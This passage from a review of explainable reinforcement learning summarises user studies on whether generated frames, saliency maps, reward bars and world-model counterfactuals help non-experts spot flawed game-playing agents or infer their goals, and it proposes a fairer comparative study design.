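It took several attempts to find a suitable flaw. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half, and an agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of its time sheltering under the shields. Hiding the shields from the agent had no effect, because it learned where they were. An agent that couldn't see its own ship needed 160 million steps of training, but then scored about as well as the normal agent, and people couldn't identify it just by watching.

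The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. After playing the game and watching a video of each agent, they said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the shields. They then looked at ten explanations for each agent and ticked the objects they thought it paid attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own ticks and answered the original questions again.

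Half of the participants received generated frames. The other half received real frames, chosen from 25 million recorded steps because the agent's internal numbers were similar but it acted differently. The table shows how many people in each group picked the flawed agent.

| Explanation | When asked | Right agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frame | Before | 17 | 10 | 3 |
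| Generated frame | After | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Nearest real frame | Before | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| Nearest real frame | After | 14 | 9 | 7 |

With generated frames, the share of participants who picked the right agent rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% also named the flaw, which nobody had done from the videos. With real frames, that share fell from 63% to 47%, and 17% named the flaw. Random guessing would get both answers right 12.5% of the time.

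The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and sometimes the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. Olson and colleagues conclude that giving no explanation is better than giving a bad one. That is a bit too strong, because the fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14) and the number of wrong answers didn't change, while more people said they couldn't tell.

The generated frames were well suited to revealing this flaw. The ship never moved in the blind agent's pictures, so participants only had to notice that one object always stayed in place, without understanding how the agent responded to anything else. Olson and colleagues also used a stronger setting for the blind agent to make the changes in its pictures easier to see. This difference could have given the flawed agent away, and using the same setting for both agents would have ruled that out.

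### Telling strategies apart in Pac-Man

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) gave the generated frames to the same two Space Invaders agents and checked which actions they chose. With Olson's method, the normal agent chose the intended action in only 18% of cases and the blind agent in 17%. So people may have found the flaw using pictures that mostly didn't make the agent choose the action they were supposed to illustrate. These figures might be somewhat too low, since Huber and colleagues filled the agent's input with four copies of each generated frame, which removes all motion.

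Under the same conditions, their own method achieved 70% and 53%. It treats the frames that lead to each action as a separate style and converts frames between styles, much as other programs turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. A generator receives a frame and a desired action and produces a new frame. A second network estimates whether the new frame looks real and which action the agent would take. Converting the new frame back to the original action should restore the original frame, which discourages unnecessary changes. Because the second network only imitates the agent, some new frames still don't lead the agent to take the desired action.

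The study with people used three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned from the game's normal score, in which eating blue ghosts is worth the most. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for every step it stayed alive. Participants saw five frames from each agent's play, with or without altered versions, and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong ones. They averaged 0.80 out of three points without explanations, 1.18 with Olson's method and 1.65 with the new method.

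Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group, then excluded seven from the group with the new method, two from the group with Olson's method and none from the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered frames, which the group without explanations didn't have. The exclusions may therefore have removed careless participants only from the groups with explanations. But even if the seven had been included and had each scored only 0.80, the average for the new method would still have been about 1.45.

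Participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to earn points or to survive. Neither kind of explanation improved these choices. The agent trained to stay alive lasted about 6,490 steps on average, roughly nine times as long as the others, but it averaged only 944 points, compared with 2,036 for the agent trained on the normal score. Someone can recognize that an agent avoids ghosts and still wrongly assume that this earns more points.

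### Saliency maps and reward bars

An earlier study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), asked 124 people with no AI training to describe an agent's reasoning in their own words. The agent played a small strategy game built for the study. At each of 14 decision points, it had to attack an object in one of four parts of the map. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw all three.

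The reward bars come from an agent that learns a separate action value for each type of reward, such as destroying enemy forts or damaging friendly ones, and adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the agent values attacking a fort at 120 for destroying it and −30 for later damage to friends, and attacking a tank at 70 for destroying it and 0 for later damage. The totals, 90 and 70, show that it prefers to attack the fort, and the bars for the separate values show the trade-off behind that preference. The agent chooses by adding up these values, so the bars show part of its actual calculation.

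The saliency maps were more specific than those made by blurring because Anderson and colleagues changed one property of an object at a time, for example turning a friend into an enemy or a big object into a small one.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions. Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005).

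Participants had also predicted the agent's next target before seeing each explanation, with quite different results. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group improved with practice. In some situations, no group did better than guessing. In one of these, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, because the agent's choice depended on its own health, which the saliency maps showed more clearly.

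At three other decision points, the group with both kinds of explanation made the worst predictions and the group with none made the best. People with both had a lot of information to consider, and they ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At one of these decision points, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both tried to weigh the agent's health, the enemies' health and which objects were friendly, and guessed wrong.

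The study also revealed a flaw that nobody had planted. The agent predicted large penalties for harming friends even when it attacked enemies. It had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and its action values still reflected those attacks after they stopped. Eight participants noticed the flaw, all of whom had seen reward bars. This success rate is low, but nobody had told participants to look for a flaw, which made the task more realistic than choosing from a list of four possible faults.

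### What the world should have looked like

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, start from an action the user expected but the agent didn't take. Their agent already has a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They add a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. This model learns from the same recordings in reverse order.

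Suppose we expected the agent to flap in Flappy Bird and it did nothing. The forward model would predict the state after a flap, with the bird higher and rising. The reverse model would then draw a state from which, in the agent's experience, a flap typically led to that predicted state, perhaps with the bird lower than it really was. We could conclude that the agent didn't flap because the bird was too high. As with Olson's method, we would need to check this by giving the agent the new picture to see whether it flaps, and Singh and colleagues don't report doing that.

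The researchers tested the method in a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where agents had to make coffee from odd recipes that could include lava. The agents had trained in worlds that never changed, and they failed when the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object.

The 70 participants watched videos of these failures and saw four snapshots from each. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw what the agent would have expected at each moment. To identify the cause, participants had to pick the right object from four options and the right description of what had happened to it from another four, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

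| Change to the game | Correct without explanation (%) | Correct with explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary object removed | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| Necessary object moved | 33.3 | 86.5 |
| Necessary object blocked | 27.3 | 62.2 |
| Necessary object removed | 42.4 | 83.8 |
| All four | 26.5 | 64.9 |

Singh and colleagues had four hypotheses, and the results supported all of them:

- Explanations made people more accurate (p < 0.00001).
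- People with explanations were more satisfied (p ≈ 0.0036).
- They reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034).
- They found the task less demanding (p ≈ 0.0001).

There was no significant difference in the time per scenario, which was 3.55 minutes with explanations and 3.68 without.

The gain in accuracy is large, but the agents' training made the task easier to explain. Because the objects had always been in the same places during training, a picture of what the agent expected was probably close to a picture of the unaltered world. Participants could look for differences between it and the snapshot. Testing another group with ordinary pictures of the unaltered world would have shown how much the reverse model contributed.

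The most interesting case was the removal of an object the recipe doesn't need. This affected an agent that had only seen one arrangement, much like the Amidar agent that had memorised its moves. People reasonably assume that such a removal won't matter, and nearly three quarters of participants got this case wrong even with the explanation. An explanation would be most valuable in such cases, because intuition is misleading.

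It is also unclear whether more trust is a good result, since the agents had just failed in all four scenarios. One question asked whether participants were wary of "the tool", so participants may have been rating the error reports instead of the agent.

### Satisfied people, wrong answers

In the coffee study, accuracy, satisfaction, trust and effort all improved together, but in other studies they often didn't. All 60 participants in the planted-flaw study said the explanations were useful, including the group that became less sure of the right answer. In the Pac-Man study, people without explanations understood the agents least, but their satisfaction averaged 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for those with Olson's method. The new method doubled the understanding score but left people no more satisfied than those without explanations. Some participants complained about errors in the pictures.

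Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, directly compared such ratings with accuracy. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

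| Explanation | Correct (%) | Correct when "very confident" (%) | Self-rated understanding (1–5) | Self-rated ease (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0 | 60.3 | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 35.5 | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Next action in words | 28.7 | 20.8 | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 24.4 | 3.23 | 2.72 |

People rated the description of the next action in words almost as highly as the video, but it barely helped them identify the agent's goal. A sentence like "the agent will go left" is very easy to understand but gives almost no information about the goal. People rated the expected rewards lowest, but their accuracy with them was the second highest, mainly because only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

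*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports a similar result with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. People were about as satisfied with placebos as with explanations they could act on, but they performed better with the actionable ones.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) therefore argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as ask for their opinion of it. They also point out weaknesses in the alternative measures. The agent's next action may be easy to guess, testing people on agents' goals requires several trained agents, and response times are noisy. Trust is hard to interpret without knowing how good the agent is, because trust should fall when an explanation reveals a fault.

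It also matters whether people can still see the explanation when they answer. Singh and colleagues left it on the screen. *ACTER* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which 60 people studied ten car crashes with explanations and then had to work out how to prevent nine new crashes without explanations. One group's explanations showed which of the agent's actions to change and what to do instead, while the other group's showed only which action to change. Such a test shows whether people can apply what they learned to new cases, since they can't read the answer off an explanation.

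### Testing an object-level causal explanation in the same way

The 120-person StarCraft study measured how well people predicted the next action, and the 12 practitioners who judged the mimic tree mainly stated their preferences. The eight experts in *CausalXRL* predicted what would happen next in the game, and the 50 participants in *ReShap* only had to follow a decision tree to its output. None of these studies included a planted flaw, so we can't compare their results with the 90% from Space Invaders.

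A comparison of the methods could reasonably start with the same two Space Invaders agents. Each method would explain the same frames, chosen by a fixed rule, and participants would answer the same questions about which agent is flawed and what it can't see. An action influence model or COMET's equations describe only the game, so they could reveal the flaw only through differences in the two agents' actions.

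A mimic tree could even mislead people. Like the paddle's speed in the Breakout tree, the ship's position may help to predict the next move only because it reflects recent moves. If the tree split on the ship's position, participants would conclude that the blind agent used it. Moving the ship in the frame and running the network again would avoid this mistake, because the change can't affect the blind agent's output.

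But an explanation like "moving the ship never changes this agent's action" almost gives away the answer. A harder test would use a flaw that involves a relation between objects, such as a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Participants would study the explanations, then predict from memory whether the agent will still return the ball when the opponent's paddle is hidden. Running the altered game would show whether they were right.

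Such a study should have one group that gets no explanation and one that sees generated frames. It should also have the control group that the StarCraft study lacked, which would get a guide to the game that doesn't mention the agent. A fourth group could get explanations of a different agent as a placebo.

Such a study would also need more participants. About 30 people per group are enough to distinguish 57% from 90% reliably. But if generated frames led to 90% correct answers and a causal rule to 75%, each group would need about 100 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
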